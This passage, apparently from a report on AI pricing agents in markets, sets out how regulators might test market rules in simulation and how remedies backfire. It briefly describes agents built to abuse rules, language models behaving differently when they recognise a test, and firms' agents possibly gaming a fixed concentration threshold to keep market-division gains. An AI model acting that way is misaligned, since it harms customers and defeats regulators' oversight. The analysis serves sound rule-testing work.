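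The UK's Competition and Markets Authority can investigate a whole market and order changes even if nobody has broken the law. Germany gave its Federal Cartel Office a similar power in 2023. Such powers suit unintended equilibria better than a search for an agreement among sellers, because the authority can change the rule that produced the outcome, though it still has to predict how sellers will adapt to the new rule.

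### Testing a rule before launch

A marketplace or regulator could make that prediction more reliable by testing the rule first. The following procedure combines methods from several studies.

1. **Set the aim in numbers.** The designer writes down the outcomes that would count as success or failure, including prices, the effective number of sellers and the quality of service. *Agent Bazaar*'s score shows what can go wrong if prices to customers are missing from the list.
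2. **Use several kinds of agent.** The simulated market needs fixed repricing formulas, learning algorithms and language models from different companies, both alone and mixed. It also needs agents that try to abuse the rule. Ng and Shen's six rounds of attacks are an example.
3. **Compare several rules.** Each candidate should face the same agents and the same random events, alongside the current rule and no rule at all. Rawat did something similar for auctions by varying many settings at once.
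4. **Force deviations.** The designer makes one seller cut its price, adds a newcomer and replaces one agent's model with an update. Tran and Yu's audit covers the price cut.
5. **Fix the settings and test again.** In *Institutional AI*, the researchers screened a few versions of the governance graph, tried the best on a second family of models and varied its main parts. They then fixed every setting before the 90 runs that they report. A stricter test would use models that played no part in the choice.
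6. **Release the rule in stages.** Idowu and colleagues recommend moving from simulation to limited trials and only then to full use, with people able to suspend agents or stop the market.

Researchers have tried the first five steps separately, but no one seems to have taken the same rule through all six. Staged release is the least tested. Germany introduced its noon rule nationwide, although it could in principle have started with a few states.

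An online marketplace could choose product categories at random for a trial. It would have to put all of a seller's categories in the same group, because the seller's software might apply behaviour learned in one category to another. The trial would also have to be long, since margins at German petrol stations took about a year to respond to pricing software.

A language model may behave differently in a simulation if it recognises the test, and more runs cannot fix this. Its successor may also behave differently from the model tested, so the designer needs to repeat the test when the agents change, even if the rule stays the same.

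### How a remedy creates a new problem

Agents adapt to a remedy as they adapted to the original rule. In *Institutional AI*, a firm that has been fined can regain good standing only while the Herfindahl index is at most 0.65. Two firms that split a product's sales 77 to 23 stay just within that limit, although the competitive split is 64 to 36. They could therefore keep some of the gains from market division and still regain good standing. The study does not show that any firms did this on purpose, but every run under the governance graph ended with at least some concentration or specialisation above the competitive level. The researchers warn that firms might learn to game fixed thresholds.

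A remedy can also replace one market failure with another. The random third seller ended high prices in the DeepSeek market by forcing them below the competitive level. Sellers in that market could not go bankrupt. In *Agent Bazaar*, where they could, price wars left few of them in business. If the same happened after a regulator added a competitor, prices might fall for a while and then rise as the market consolidated.

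Hiding information involves a similar trade-off. If an operator publishes prices late or only as averages, sellers find it harder to punish a rival's price cut. But if customers receive the same figures, cutting prices also becomes less rewarding. The operator could show live prices to customers and delayed ones to sellers, but a seller can use a buying agent to see the live prices.

Rules against fake sellers can protect established sellers. In *Agent Bazaar*, starting new accounts at a rating of 0.3 instead of 0.8 would remove a cheating seller's reason to keep replacing accounts, but it would also give every honest newcomer the rating of a known cheat. A refundable deposit would let honest newcomers start with a better rating, but a large company can afford one more easily than a person selling a single car.
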